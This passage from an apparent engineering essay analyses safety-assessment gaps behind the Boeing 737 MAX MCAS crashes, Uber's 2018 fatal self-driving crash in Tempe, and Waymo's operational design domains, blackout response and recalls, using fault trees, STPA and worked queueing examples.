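According to the Ethiopian Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau's *Investigation Report on Accident to the B737-MAX8 Reg. ET-AVJ* (2022), the left sensor's reading jumped to 74.5 degrees in three-quarters of a second shortly after lift-off, while the right sensor's reading never exceeded 15.3. When the flaps came up, MCAS trimmed for nine seconds and moved the stabilizer to 2.1 units; the take-off setting had been 5.6. The captain pulled back on the control column with more than 90 pounds of force but trimmed back only part of the way. MCAS activated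 again five seconds later.

The captain reversed this second movement, but the aircraft was still out of trim from the first. The crew then discussed the cutout switches. A third MCAS command produced no movement, which suggests that they had used them. Doing so stopped MCAS but also disabled the electric switches that could have restored the trim, so the pilots had to keep pulling on the control columns.

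About 32 seconds before impact, the recorder shows two brief nose-up inputs from the pilots' switches, which suggests that the crew had restored the power. Five seconds later, MCAS activated for the last time and moved the stabilizer from 2.3 units to 1. The force on the column eased from 100 pounds to 78. Within 3.5 seconds the nose went from slightly above the horizon to almost 8 degrees below it, and the crew never regained control.

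### Three seconds

Before certification, a manufacturer lists the ways each function could fail and rates each failure as minor, major, hazardous or catastrophic. The rating determines how rare the failure must be and how closely engineers have to study it. Boeing rated an unwanted MCAS activation in normal flight as major, which allowed it to happen about once in 100,000 flight hours, while a hazardous rating would have required it to be a hundred times rarer.

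The rating depended on the pilots. The NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process*, a set of recommendations that the US accident investigators published in September 2019, lists four assumptions that Boeing used:

- Pilots would readily recognise an unwanted control input and could override it by moving the controls in the normal way.
- Overriding it would not take exceptional skill or strength.
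- Pilots would act immediately to reduce any extra force on the column, for example by trimming.
- Pilots would follow the emergency procedures they had memorised.

KNKT adds that Boeing followed FAA guidance in expecting a response within three seconds. The Lion Air captain pulled on the column within two seconds of the first activation, but did not use the trim switches until MCAS had run for ten seconds. At the second activation, he used them after eight seconds. Pulling on the column is a natural reaction to a falling nose, but it does not correct the trim that is pushing the nose down. Neither crew had read about MCAS in their flight manuals before the Lion Air crash, because Boeing had proposed leaving it out and the FAA had agreed.

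Boeing tested the assumptions in a flight simulator by moving the stabilizer at the rate and for the time that MCAS would. Pilots saw the trim wheel turn, felt the column grow heavier and saw the nose drop. The tests did not simulate a faulty angle-of-attack sensor, which would also have set off the stick shaker and the warnings of disagreeing airspeed and altitude readings. Boeing told the NTSB that it was testing how pilots responded to the stabilizer's movement, regardless of the cause. But the cause affected how the accident crews responded, because they had to interpret several alarms at once, and the noise of the stick shaker may have masked the sound of the trim wheel.

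The analysts had also studied faults separately. One assessment considered how bad sensor data would affect the pilots' displays, and another considered unwanted stabilizer movement. KNKT found that nobody had assessed the combined effects of one bad sensor on the displays and the stabilizer. Boeing's engineers and test pilots discussed repeated activations but judged them no worse than a single one, because they assumed pilots would trim each one out.

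When Boeing raised the limit to 2.5 degrees, it reviewed the hazard ratings and left them unchanged. KNKT's report is inconsistent about how much of this review took place in the simulator. According to one passage, pilots tested the larger movement at low speed and rated it minor, but according to another, they never tested more than 0.6 degrees.

The problem with the 737 MAX was mainly a gap in the model (M). The requirement (R) was a controllable aircraft, and M assumed that crews would trim promptly and fully. Unlike the assumption about Ariane 4's flight path, this one was written down, and the regulator had accepted it. Boeing had tested it, but in a simulator that left out the conditions most likely to prove it wrong.

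### Fault trees

A fault tree starts with an unwanted event, such as losing control of the aircraft, and works down to the combinations of failures that could cause it. An OR gate requires any one of the events below it, and an AND gate requires all of them. A related method, failure modes and effects analysis, starts from each component and works upwards. Boeing had to use these methods only for failures rated hazardous or catastrophic, so it made no fault tree for unwanted MCAS activation, which was rated lower. KNKT believes the two methods would have exposed MCAS's reliance on one sensor.

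A simple fault tree for the accidents joins two events with an AND gate: a false reading activates MCAS, and the crew fails to counter it. In more than 240 million flight hours on 737s, Boeing counted 25 stick-shaker activations around take-off, mostly caused by sensor failures, which suggests roughly one false reading in 10 million hours. The tree gives no crashes if every crew responds correctly. If one crew in ten fails, it gives one crash in 100 million hours, ten times the usual limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion hours.

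The result therefore depends heavily on the chance that a crew fails, which nobody had measured. That chance has to be estimated for this particular fault, because the sensor that activates MCAS also sets off alarms that distract the crew. Two of the three crews described above lost their aircraft. Three flights are too few to estimate a rate, but they make a figure near zero hard to believe. According to KNKT, the standard analysis left human error out of the probabilities, even where it relied on the crew to contain a failure.

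### System-Theoretic Process Analysis

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, developed System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) for accidents in which unsafe interactions matter as much as broken parts. The *STPA Handbook* (2018), by Leveson and John Thomas, divides the method into four steps:

1. Define the losses to prevent and the hazards, meaning the states of the system that could lead to them. Here the loss is a crash, and one hazard is more nose-down trim than the pilots can hold.
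2. Draw the control structure, which shows who or what sends commands and what feedback each controller gets. MCAS and the pilots both command the stabilizer. MCAS gets a sensor reading, and the pilots get instruments, alarms, column forces and a turning trim wheel.
3. Take each command and ask how it could be unsafe. STPA uses four types of unsafe control action for this.
4. Work out scenarios that could lead to each unsafe action, including wrong feedback and a controller's mistaken picture of the situation.

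For the MCAS command "trim nose-down", the third step might produce this:

| Type of unsafe control action | Applied to MCAS |
|---|---|
| Not providing the command | MCAS does not trim when the angle of attack is really high, and the column feels too light near a stall. |
| Providing the command | MCAS trims when the angle of attack is normal. |
| Providing it too early, too late or in the wrong order | MCAS trims again five seconds after a pilot's correction, before the aircraft is back in trim. |
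| Stopping it too soon or applying it too long | MCAS keeps trimming past the point where the pilots can hold the nose up with the column. |

For the second row, the fourth step leads directly to a false reading from the only sensor in use. For the third row, an analyst would also examine the pilots' commands and ask why the pilots might stop trimming too soon. They might not know that another activation was coming, or they might be busy with a checklist for a different problem.

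A fault tree works well for analyzing the reliance on a single sensor. It is less likely to reveal the repeated activation, because the reset was a deliberate part of the design, and an analyst looking for failures has no particular reason to list it. In STPA, the analyst considers the timing of every command. But STPA does not estimate probabilities, so it gives no direct way to rank the many scenarios it produces.

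### Finding hazards before an accident

Anyone who knows how the two flights ended can fill in that table in a few minutes. A fairer test of STPA is whether it finds more than other methods when the analysts do not know what will go wrong.

In *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques for Safety-Critical Software* (2015), Abdulkhaleq and Wagner had 21 students apply STPA, fault trees and failure modes analysis to a train door controller, an anti-lock brake and an aircraft collision-avoidance system. STPA produced a wider range of software safety requirements but took beginners longer. *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA Safety Analysis Methods* (Sulaman and colleagues, 2019) reports similar results from STPA and failure modes analysis on a car's collision-avoidance system.

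Leveson and Thomas report stronger evidence in their handbook. In some comparisons, the system had already had an accident unknown to the analysts, and only STPA found its cause. This is the right kind of test, but the report comes from the method's developers, and a few successes don't establish how often STPA would miss a cause. Counting requirements is a weaker measure because a long list can still omit the one that matters.

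I think STPA would probably have put repeated activation on Boeing's list, but Boeing had already considered and dismissed it. An STPA team with the same beliefs about pilots could have filled in the third row and then dismissed it for the same reason. The method would have helped only if someone had then tested whether crews trimmed fully every time with the alarms sounding.

Boeing had some warning signs years before the crashes. The US House transportation committee's final report on the MAX (2020) found that in 2012 a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted MCAS activation in a simulator, and considered the result catastrophic. In 2015 a Boeing engineer asked in an email whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. These cases suggest that Boeing needed better ways to act on doubts about its assumptions, as well as to find hazards.

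### Disagreement about the pilots

Boeing argued that it had followed accepted practice, and KNKT agreed that the assumptions about pilots matched industry guidelines. But KNKT still listed those assumptions first among nine contributing factors. It also listed the reliance on a single sensor, the lack of guidance on MCAS, the faulty repair, the incomplete maintenance log and the accident crew's poor coordination.

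The Ethiopian investigators named only MCAS as the probable cause. Both the American and the French investigators then published separate comments, which Flightradar24 called highly unusual. The NTSB (2022) released remarks that Ethiopia had left out of its report. It complained that the report paid too little attention to human performance, and later added further objections (NTSB, 2023). In AviationPros' *Final Report on Boeing 737 Max Crash Sparks Dispute Over Pilot Error*, John Lauber, a former NTSB member who later worked for Airbus, said investigators should have explored more fully why the crew did not take effective action.

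This is consistent with the NTSB's criticism of Boeing in 2019, though it may look like an attempt to move the blame from Boeing to the pilots. To stop assuming an ideal crew, designers need detailed evidence about what real crews do and why. An investigation that stops at the software does not provide that evidence, and neither does a verdict of pilot error, since the next crew may well make the same mistake.

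The NTSB made seven recommendations to the FAA. It wanted manufacturers to consider every alert that could accompany a failure, and to change the design, procedures or training where pilots might not respond as assumed. It also asked for reliable methods of testing such assumptions, and for systems that show pilots which action is most urgent. In 2002, a joint study by the FAA and industry had already found that nobody had a method for estimating how likely human error was with a particular design.

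### Changes to the aircraft and the rules

The FAA grounded the MAX for 20 months. Boeing's revised software compares the readings from both sensors and does not activate MCAS if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees. MCAS can activate only once each time the angle of attack rises above the threshold, and it must stop while the pilots can still control the aircraft with the column alone. Boeing said that these changes would prevent the flight control conditions of the Lion Air accident from ever happening again.

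Boeing also fixed the alert for when the sensors disagree. The alert was meant to be standard, but on the original MAX it worked only if the airline had bought an optional display. Pilots now receive simulator training and have eight new or revised procedures.

The FAA also set a broader requirement that, after any foreseeable failure of the stabilizer system, safe flight must not depend on how quickly the crew carries out an emergency procedure. Applying this requirement revealed that an extremely unlikely fault in a flight control computer could also move the stabilizer and require a prompt response, so Boeing added a monitor that detects and stops the faulty commands. This time the evaluations included airline crews as well as Boeing's own pilots.

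With only two sensors, the software can detect that they disagree but not which one is wrong, so it has to switch MCAS off, which is the first row of the STPA table. The FAA accepted this after tests showed that the aircraft's basic stall behaviour met the rules with or without MCAS. In 2022 Congress went further and required a third source of angle-of-attack data on the MAX and a way for pilots to silence a false stick-shaker warning.

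The Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of 2020 requires manufacturers to tell the FAA about any system that can change an aircraft's flight path without a command from the pilots. In 2024 the FAA revised its system safety rules to apply more consistent criteria across aircraft systems and limit the risk from failures that can stay hidden. The amount of analysis still depends on how severe engineers judge a failure to be, and that judgement often includes an assumption about what the crew will do.

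## Uber's 2018 fatal crash: pedestrians outside crosswalks

Like Boeing, Uber relied on a person to step in when its software went wrong. In 2018 the company's self-driving unit was testing modified Volvo XC90s on public roads in Tempe, Arizona, each with one employee, the operator, in the driver's seat. On the night of 18 March, one of them hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a wide road more than 100 metres from the nearest crosswalk. The car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds earlier, but the software never identified her as a pedestrian, and it predicted a collision only 1.2 seconds before the impact.

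### Labels, goals and tracking history

The official accident report, NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), describes how the software predicted movement. The software combined readings from radars, cameras and a lidar, which measures distances with laser light, and labeled each object as a vehicle, pedestrian, bicycle or other. It then predicted the object's path from its past positions, called its tracking history, and from a goal it assigned based on the label. For example, it usually assigned a vehicle in a traffic lane the goal of following that lane. It then planned a route for the car that avoided the predicted paths.

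Three of the prediction rules mattered in Tempe:

- When an object's label changed, the software stopped using its tracking history.
- An object labelled "other" had no goal. The software treated it as stationary and ignored it unless it was directly in the car's path.
- A pedestrian had no goal away from a crosswalk. The software could still predict a crossing from the person's measured speed, but only while the label stayed "pedestrian".

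The car's records show what the software made of Herzberg:

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (from radar) | None |
| 5.2 | Other (from lidar, as are all later labels) | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches several times between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and along the left lane |
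| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, directly ahead |

After most label changes, the software treated the pedestrian as a new, stationary object. When a label lasted a little longer, the software predicted that she would travel along the lane, as vehicles and bicycles usually do.

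The NTSB gives two explanations for why the software did not label the victim as a pedestrian. In one passage, it attributes the wrong label to the lack of a crosswalk. In another, it states that the software could identify pedestrians but did not expect them to jaywalk. The second explanation fits the software's rules better, since they provided for pedestrians outside crosswalks.

### The last 1.2 seconds

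At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software planned to steer to the right of an apparently stationary object. Within 0.3 seconds Herzberg had moved further into the lane and the plan no longer worked. This now counted as an emergency, which Uber defined as a situation where avoiding a collision would require decelerating at more than 7 metres per second squared (m/s²) or increasing the deceleration by more than 5 m/s² each second.

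In an emergency, the software delayed braking for one second, or until the operator took over, while it checked the hazard and looked for another path. It did not warn the operator when this delay began. When the delay ended, 0.2 seconds remained before impact. The software was designed to brake hard only if that could prevent a collision, not just to make one less severe, so it sounded an alarm and started to plan a gradual slowdown. The operator turned the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit the pedestrian at 39 mph, and braked 0.7 seconds after the impact.

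The pause used up most of the time left, but removing it would probably not have prevented the collision. On that dry road the Volvo could brake at about 9 m/s², enough to stop from 43 mph in about 21 metres, and Herzberg was about 22 metres away when the emergency began. But Uber limited how quickly the software could increase braking, so it took 1.4 seconds to reach the software's maximum of 7 m/s². With the same limits and no pause, the car would still have hit her at roughly 30 to 35 mph.

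An earlier and much gentler response would have been enough to avoid the collision. *Learning from the Failure of Autonomous and Intelligent Systems* (Macrae, 2022) reports that police calculated Herzberg needed to walk only another 2.1 feet to clear the car. At her pace this would have taken about 0.4 seconds, and driving 10 per cent slower for the last four seconds would have given her that time.

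### A reason for each rule

Most of these rules make sense individually. Vehicles usually follow their lanes. Nobody knows where an unidentified object is heading, and a car that expected every such object to move into its path would keep stopping. Uber added the pause because the software raised false alarms, and braking suddenly for no reason is also dangerous. Uber's test cars had already been in 37 crashes and incidents while driving themselves, and in 25 of these another vehicle rear-ended the test car.

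The NTSB gives no reason why the software discarded the tracking history. One plausible reason is that a changed label may mean the software has confused two objects, so the old positions could belong to something else.

But each rule was safe only under conditions that the others did not guarantee. Predicting a pedestrian's path from measured speed required a stable label. Waiting one second required a prediction made several seconds ahead, or an operator already watching the road. In Tempe, an unstable label led to a wrong prediction, which led to a plan to steer around a stationary object. By the time that plan failed, it was too late to brake within the limits.

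### Two trackers compared

Rounded figures from the crash show how much the lost history mattered. Suppose a person is walking across the road at 1.6 metres per second and is 3 metres from the kerb when the car first detects her. After 5.6 seconds she is 12 metres from the kerb, in the middle of the car's lane, which extends from about 10 to 14 metres. Suppose also that the lidar measures her position every 0.1 seconds, with an error of up to 10 centimetres.

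Tracker A discards its history when the label changes to "bicycle", 2.6 seconds before the impact. One reading later, the pedestrian is 8 metres from the kerb and A has two readings. She has moved 16 centimetres between them, but the combined measurement error can be as large as 20 centimetres. A's estimate of her speed could therefore be anything from 0.4 metres per second backwards to 3.6 forwards, which would put her between 7 and 17 metres from the kerb at the time of impact. This range is too wide to be useful, so A uses the goal for a bicycle instead and predicts that she will follow the left lane.

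Tracker B has kept every lidar reading since 5.2 seconds before the impact. Over 2.7 seconds, a position error of 20 centimetres changes the estimated speed by less than 0.1 metres per second. Tracker B predicts that the pedestrian will be 12 metres from the kerb, give or take 30 centimetres, whatever label the system gives her.

B could have made a useful prediction much earlier. At 4.2 seconds, one second of readings puts her future position between 11 and 13 metres, inside the car's lane. The car is then about 80 metres away and could stop in that distance by braking at 2.5 m/s², about a third of Uber's limit.

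Keeping the history would help only if the software also gave it enough weight. If the goal for a bicycle still overrode the measured speed, B would make the same mistake as A.

### The operator, the Volvo's brakes and the company

The NTSB named the operator's inattention as the probable cause. The operator's phone was streaming a television show, and the operator looked down for about a third of the time the car was moving, including five of the last six seconds. An attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to respond. But the NTSB also cited research showing that people are very poor at monitoring automation and get worse when it rarely fails. This operator had already completed the route 73 times with the software driving.

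Until autumn 2017, Uber put two people in each car, an operator and a second person who kept notes on unusual events. After a tablet simplified the note-taking, Uber removed the second person so that it could run more cars. Supervisors could check on the remaining operators through cameras inside the cars but rarely did. Uber still caught 18 operators breaking its phone policy in the 11 months to February 2018, so it had evidence that some were not watching the road.

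The Volvo came with its own automatic emergency braking, which could detect pedestrians. Uber's system switched this off whenever it was driving, because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritise conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements. Its braking system avoided her in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three, although the simulation assumed ideal sensors. Thatcham Research, a British test centre, re-created the crash on a closed course with a motorised dummy pushing a bicycle, and the standard car either missed the dummy or slowed considerably before hitting it.

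Uber's self-driving unit had no safety division and no formal safety plan, and its head of operations was also its safety manager. Macrae adds that engineers could put new software on public roads before it had passed a defined set of track tests, and that staff who noticed a danger could not halt testing. With nobody responsible for the safety of the whole system, the unit had delayed the software's braking, switched off Volvo's automatic braking and removed the second employee from the car. Each decision left more to the remaining operator.

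Uber's software did not account for pedestrians crossing outside crosswalks, although the company's staff knew that people do this. The training course taught operators to watch for jaywalkers, and operators told investigators that they met them routinely. Uber's cars had driven this route about 50,000 times. A hazard analysis that included the operators would probably have found the gap.

### What Uber changed

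Uber stopped testing on public roads the day after the crash and resumed in December 2018, on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at no more than 25 mph. The new software kept an object's history when its label changed and could predict a pedestrian crossing the road at any point. It no longer paused before emergency braking, and it could increase braking four times as fast as before. It braked hard even when that could only make a collision less severe. Uber moved its radars to another frequency so that Volvo's emergency braking could stay on. It put a second employee back in each car, installed a camera that sounded a chime when the driver looked away for several seconds, and created a separate safety department.

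Uber ran the sensor data from the crash through its September 2018 software. According to NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, Uber found that this version would have identified Herzberg as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the impact and started braking more than 4 seconds before it. This shows that the changes fixed the known failure, but the engineers already knew which case the software had to pass. Uber also reported no increase in false alarms after removing the pause, but it had tested this only at low speed.

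### Can a list of object types be complete?

Uber's list of object types was complete from the start, but only because anything without a better label became "other". The problem was that the software assumed unidentified objects stay still and pedestrians cross at crosswalks. Adding jaywalking corrects only the assumption about pedestrians. More object types would leave fewer objects in "other", but there will always be some, and the software still needs a safe assumption about them.

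Rare types of object are also hard to learn. Peri (2026) reports in *Towards Scalable Open-World 3D Perception* that detection is nearly solved for a few common types, such as cars and pedestrians, but still difficult for many rare ones, such as strollers and debris. A standard benchmark, nuScenes, obscures part of this problem by counting children and police officers as pedestrians, a group whose score depends mostly on ordinary adults. On a version that scores rare types separately, Peri's combination of camera and lidar detectors reached 51.4 on a 100-point accuracy scale, 5.9 points higher than earlier work.

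Labels can switch even when the list is good. *Formalizing and Evaluating Requirements of Perception Systems for Automated Vehicles* (2022) uses the Tempe crash to argue for precise requirements on perception software, written in a logic that covers space and time. One such requirement could be that an object keeps the same label while it stays in view. Engineers could search recorded drives for violations without knowing in advance which objects would cause them, and Uber's 50,000 trips very likely contained many. This check would probably have exposed the switching labels. But if the software had labelled Herzberg a bicycle throughout, it would have met the requirement and could still have predicted that she would follow the lane.

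Unstable tracking also occurred in a 2023 crash described in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024). Another driver hit a pedestrian, and then a Cruise robotaxi hit her too. The robotaxi had tracked her for 36 seconds but dropped the track two seconds before the impact, then detected and classified her only intermittently.

### Predicting motion without naming the object

An alternative is to measure the motion of everything around the car, whatever it is. One method divides a map of the surroundings into small cells, marks which are occupied, and predicts where their contents will go. *Weakly and Self-Supervised Class-Agnostic Motion Prediction for Autonomous Driving* (2025) points out that this predicts motion for every region, whereas older methods do so only for objects they have detected. Another method, called scene flow, estimates how each lidar point moves between consecutive scans.

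Peri argues that accurate motion estimates matter more than labels when a car has to swerve or brake. UniFlow, a scene-flow model from the same thesis, was trained on several datasets recorded with different lidars. It improved on the best earlier results by 5.1 per cent on Waymo's data and 35.2 per cent on nuScenes, and also worked on truck data it had not been trained on.

Some of these models learn without human labels, so nobody has to draw up a list of types for them. *Motion Inspired Unsupervised Perception and Prediction in Autonomous Driving*, by Najibi, Ji and colleagues at the robotaxi company Waymo, uses motion to teach a model about moving objects of any kind. *SelfOccFlow*, by Timoneda, Herb and colleagues (2026), learns which parts of the space around a car are occupied and how they move, also without human labels.

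Slow pedestrians are difficult for these methods too. *Integrating Specialized and Generic Agent Motion Prediction with Dynamic Occupancy Grid Maps* (2026) reports that pedestrians are so small and slow that they soon tend to vanish from the predicted grid of moving objects. To prevent this, it proposes carrying the occupied cells forward along their predicted motion.

Motion alone also leaves out useful information. A person waiting at the kerb and a lamp post both have a speed of zero, but only the person may step into the road. Companies therefore combine the two approaches. Aurora (2021), which develops self-driving trucks, described tracking unrecognised objects as generic ones and predicting their paths without knowing what they were. In Aurora's *Seeing with superhuman clarity* (2026), one layer of software identifies known types and a second examines the sensor data that the first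 cannot match to a known type. The second layer estimates from an object's size, likely material and motion whether the truck must avoid it, since the truck can safely hit a plastic bag but not a cinder block. Near El Paso, this layer detected a charred trailer partly blocking the lane, which was unlike anything in its training, and the truck drove around it. Uber's software lacked this behaviour for objects it labelled "other". However, one success does not show how often Aurora's second layer misses something.

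Waymo has moved away from hand-written descriptions of objects. Its co-chief executive, Dmitri Dolgov, told Understanding AI in *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think* that nobody can list a set of variables sufficient for good driving. Understanding AI infers from an earlier Waymo paper that the software now represents each object by a string of numbers whose meaning it learns in training. In principle, a person pushing a bicycle can then have some features of a pedestrian and some of a cyclist, without switching between the two. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) confirms that the company's model passes on learned representations as well as named objects. Waymo's system also includes a slower model that interprets whole scenes. For example, if a vehicle is on fire beside a clear lane, this model can prompt the car to turn around,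 although measurements of motion would give it no reason to.

Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) acknowledges that it is impossible to find every unusual case in advance. Waymo's cars therefore have a separate safety system that checks each planned path against physical limits and traffic laws, and can block a path that risks a collision. Volvo's emergency braking could have done a similar job in Tempe. But such a check is useful only if it doesn't repeat the main system's mistakes. Waymo calls its check independent, but in its 2025 description the main model also produces signals for validating the path, so the check could miss an object that the main model misses.

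## Waymo's robotaxis in 2025 and 2026: describing where a car may drive

Uber relied on an employee in the driver's seat to take over when its software failed. Waymo's robotaxis carry passengers with that seat empty, so the company has to decide beforehand which conditions the cars may drive in and what they should do when those conditions end. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, puts the fleet at 4,488 cars in November 2026. Over the previous year, Waymo's cars had blocked traffic during a power cut, passed stopped school buses and driven into freeway construction zones.

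### Writing an operational design domain

The operational design domain (ODD), the stated conditions in which an automated system is designed to operate, is the part of the environment model M that engineers write down deliberately. The standard ISO 34503 arranges these conditions in a taxonomy with three main branches. Scenery covers fixed surroundings such as lanes and junctions, environmental conditions include weather and wireless coverage, and dynamic elements include other traffic. Each branch divides into narrower categories and finally into attributes with values, such as the width of a lane.

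The standard uses ordinary language, which software cannot check. Skoglund, Warg and colleagues (2025), in *Formalizing Operational Design Domains with the Pkl Language*, rewrote it in Pkl, a configuration language from Apple. Their template accepts lane widths only between 2.7 and 3.2 metres. It has no default for the direction of travel, so an engineer has to choose left or right before the software will accept the ODD. This catches missing values, but only for attributes in the template.

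Every ODD also needs a rule for conditions it does not mention. *Toward an Agricultural Operational Design Domain* (Felske, Redenius and colleagues, 2025), which adapts the idea to farm machinery, describes two options from OpenODD, a draft industry format. A restrictive ODD excludes anything unlisted, while a permissive ODD includes it. Engineers can choose one option for the whole ODD or decide attribute by attribute.

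The restrictive option seems safer, but if engineers applied it literally to everything on a street, a car would leave its ODD whenever it passed something unlisted, such as a street musician. The permissive option amounts to McCarthy's conjecture that nothing unmentioned matters.

### A dark traffic signal

Suppose a company writes this restrictive ODD for a robotaxi:

| Branch | Attribute | Permitted values |
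|---|---|---|
| Scenery | Speed limit | Up to 35 mph |
| Scenery | Intersections | Traffic signals, stop signs or no control |
| Environmental conditions | Rain | None, light or moderate |
| Environmental conditions | Time | Day or night |
| Dynamic elements | Other road users | Motor vehicles, bicycles or pedestrians |

Suppose the car reaches an intersection where the signals have lost power. One engineer might say that the intersection has traffic signals and is therefore permitted. Another might say that it has no control, which is also permitted but calls for different driving. A third might say that a broken signal fits neither category, so the car has left its ODD. The restrictive rule doesn't settle this, because the engineers disagree about what the listed words cover.

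Waymo could add an attribute for the state of the signal, with the values red, amber and green. A restrictive ODD would then clearly exclude a dark signal, so the car would have to start its fallback at every one, and a power cut could stop hundreds of cars within minutes. A permissive ODD would clearly include a dark signal, but somebody would still have to decide how the car should cross the intersection.

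Waymo had made that decision, and its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. That rule covers one dark intersection, but the ODD still doesn't distinguish one dark intersection from a whole district without power, because every attribute in the table describes the surroundings of a single car.

### Coverage

Engineers measure the coverage of a test programme as the share of the ODD's listed values, or combinations of values, that the tests include. As in combinatorial testing, values that nobody has listed do not count. Leaving speed limits aside, the table above has 3 × 3 × 2 × 3 = 54 combinations, so 54 well-chosen tests give full coverage. If the company then lists four signal states (red, amber, green and dark), there are six kinds of intersection instead of three, and 108 combinations. The same 54 tests now cover at most half of them, although neither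 the car nor the road has changed.

Full coverage also does not establish how often the system will fail. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (Wiesbrock, 2026) gives the example of software that recognises 95 per cent of cats and 85 per cent of dogs. Its measured accuracy is 94 per cent in a test on 900 cats and 100 dogs, but 86 per cent in a test on 100 cats and 900 dogs. Both tests cover every category, but neither figure is right for Germany, where there are about three dogs for every four cats and the accuracy would be 90.7 per cent.

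Wiesbrock proposes adding probabilities to the ODD, including dependencies such as warmer weather in summer, and sampling test cases according to them. The report applies this method to automatic trains. Unlike combinatorial testing, it can estimate an overall failure rate. But the sampled tests, like real traffic, seldom include unusual conditions, so a company needs separate tests for rare but serious ones.

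Another difficulty is that experts can often state a range for each attribute but not how the attributes interact. Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, therefore derive the ODD from recorded operation. Each recorded condition becomes an anchor point with a bell-shaped function αᵢ around it, equal to 1 at the anchor and falling towards 0 further away. For a new condition x, the method combines them as

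α(x) = 1 − (1 − α₁(x))(1 − α₂(x)) … (1 − αₙ(x))

and counts x as inside the ODD if α(x) reaches a chosen threshold.

Suppose a car has records of safe driving at 100 km/h in dry weather and at 50 km/h in rain of 10 millimetres an hour. A table of ranges would permit speeds up to 100 km/h and rain up to 10 millimetres an hour, and therefore both at once. If the bell around each record has a width of 10 km/h and 2 millimetres an hour, driving at 100 km/h in 10 millimetres of rain an hour is five widths from both records. It scores about 0.000007, so the method excludes it. Driving at 95 km/h in 1 millimetre of rain an hour scores 0.78.

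Data can show how recorded attributes combine, but cannot supply an attribute that nobody recorded. Waymo's cars had coped with smaller power cuts before December 2025, and each of those drives would have added evidence that dark traffic signals belonged inside the operational design domain (ODD). The risk would have appeared in the records only if they had included how many other cars were waiting for help.

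### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to about a third of San Francisco. Videos showed Waymo cars stuck at intersections with their hazard lights on, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises*.

The cars had a rule for dark signals, and it mostly worked. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* says that they crossed more than 7,000 of them that day. But a car may occasionally request confirmation from a remote employee before it proceeds. So many cars did this at once that a backlog of requests formed, and some cars waited long enough to add to the traffic jams. Waymo paused the service, directed the cars to pull over and returned them to their depots in waves. It resumed service a day later.

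Waymo had introduced the confirmations as a precaution when it had few cars, and they had worked in smaller outages. The environment model included dark signals, but the company had in effect assumed that a person would always be free to answer. This model gap concerned the company's own staff and cars as much as the city's power supply.

### Independent and correlated requests

A calculation shows how a team with plenty of spare capacity can fall behind. The figures are invented because Waymo gave none for its staff or waiting times.

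Suppose 1,000 cars share ten remote agents. Each car needs help at random moments, about once every 100 minutes of driving, and an agent takes half a minute on average to answer a request. The agents then receive about 10 requests a minute and can answer 20. By the standard formula for such queues, about 4 per cent of requests wait, for an average of six seconds. More than 20 requests arrive in about one minute out of 600, and the next minute is almost certain to be quieter.

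Now the power fails in an area that contains 300 of the cars. These cars keep reaching dark signals, and each needs a confirmation once in every 12 minutes of driving. They send 25 requests a minute, and the other 700 cars still send 7. The agents can answer only 20 of these 32 requests, so a queue forms. It stops growing only when so many cars are standing still that the rest send no more than 20 requests a minute. If W is the number of minutes from a request to its answer, this happens when

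300/(12 + W) + 700/(100 + W) = 20

The solution is W = 10. At any moment 200 cars are waiting for an answer, and about 64 of them are in parts of the city that still have power.

A larger fleet makes independent requests easier to handle, but not requests with a common cause. With ten times as many cars and agents, random variation would almost never produce more requests in a minute than the agents could answer. The blackout would still be just as bad, because agents who could answer 200 requests a minute would receive 320.

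Delays could be worse on real streets than in this calculation, which assumes that a waiting car gets in nobody's way. Smith, a scholar of automated driving law, points out in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that some robotaxis were blocking others. If a blocked car also asks for help, waiting cars generate more requests, which is the kind of feedback loop that sustains a metastable failure. Speculating about the December jam, Smith also suspects that companies are bad at sorting and reassigning requests when there are too many, which could lengthen delays beyond what the staff shortage explains.

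Waymo responded by giving its cars information about regional power cuts, so that they cross dark signals with less hesitation. In the example, if each affected car needed confirmation only once every 48 minutes, the agents would receive about 13 requests a minute and could keep up. The fix addresses power cuts, but another event that affects many cars at once, such as an earthquake, could still produce a surge of requests. If it also brought down the wireless network, the agents could not answer any of them. Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, told Insurance Journal that regulators should now demand proof that robotaxis can handle an earthquake. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, wants federal rules requiring backup remote staff. Both would impose extra conditions on fleets above a certain size.

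### School buses, floods and closed lanes

The blackout was one of several events in which Waymo's cars handled a familiar road condition badly. Between December 2025 and November 2026 the company issued at least five recalls, which for a robotaxi usually means a software update or a limit on where it drives:

| Recall | Cars | Fault | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | 3,067 | Sets off again while a school bus is still showing its stop signals | Software update in November 2025 |
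| May 2026 | 3,791 | Slows but may not stop for a flooded lane on faster roads | Tighter weather limits and new maps, pending a full remedy |
| June 2026 | 3,871 | Enters freeway construction zones at speed | Software update from 16 June |
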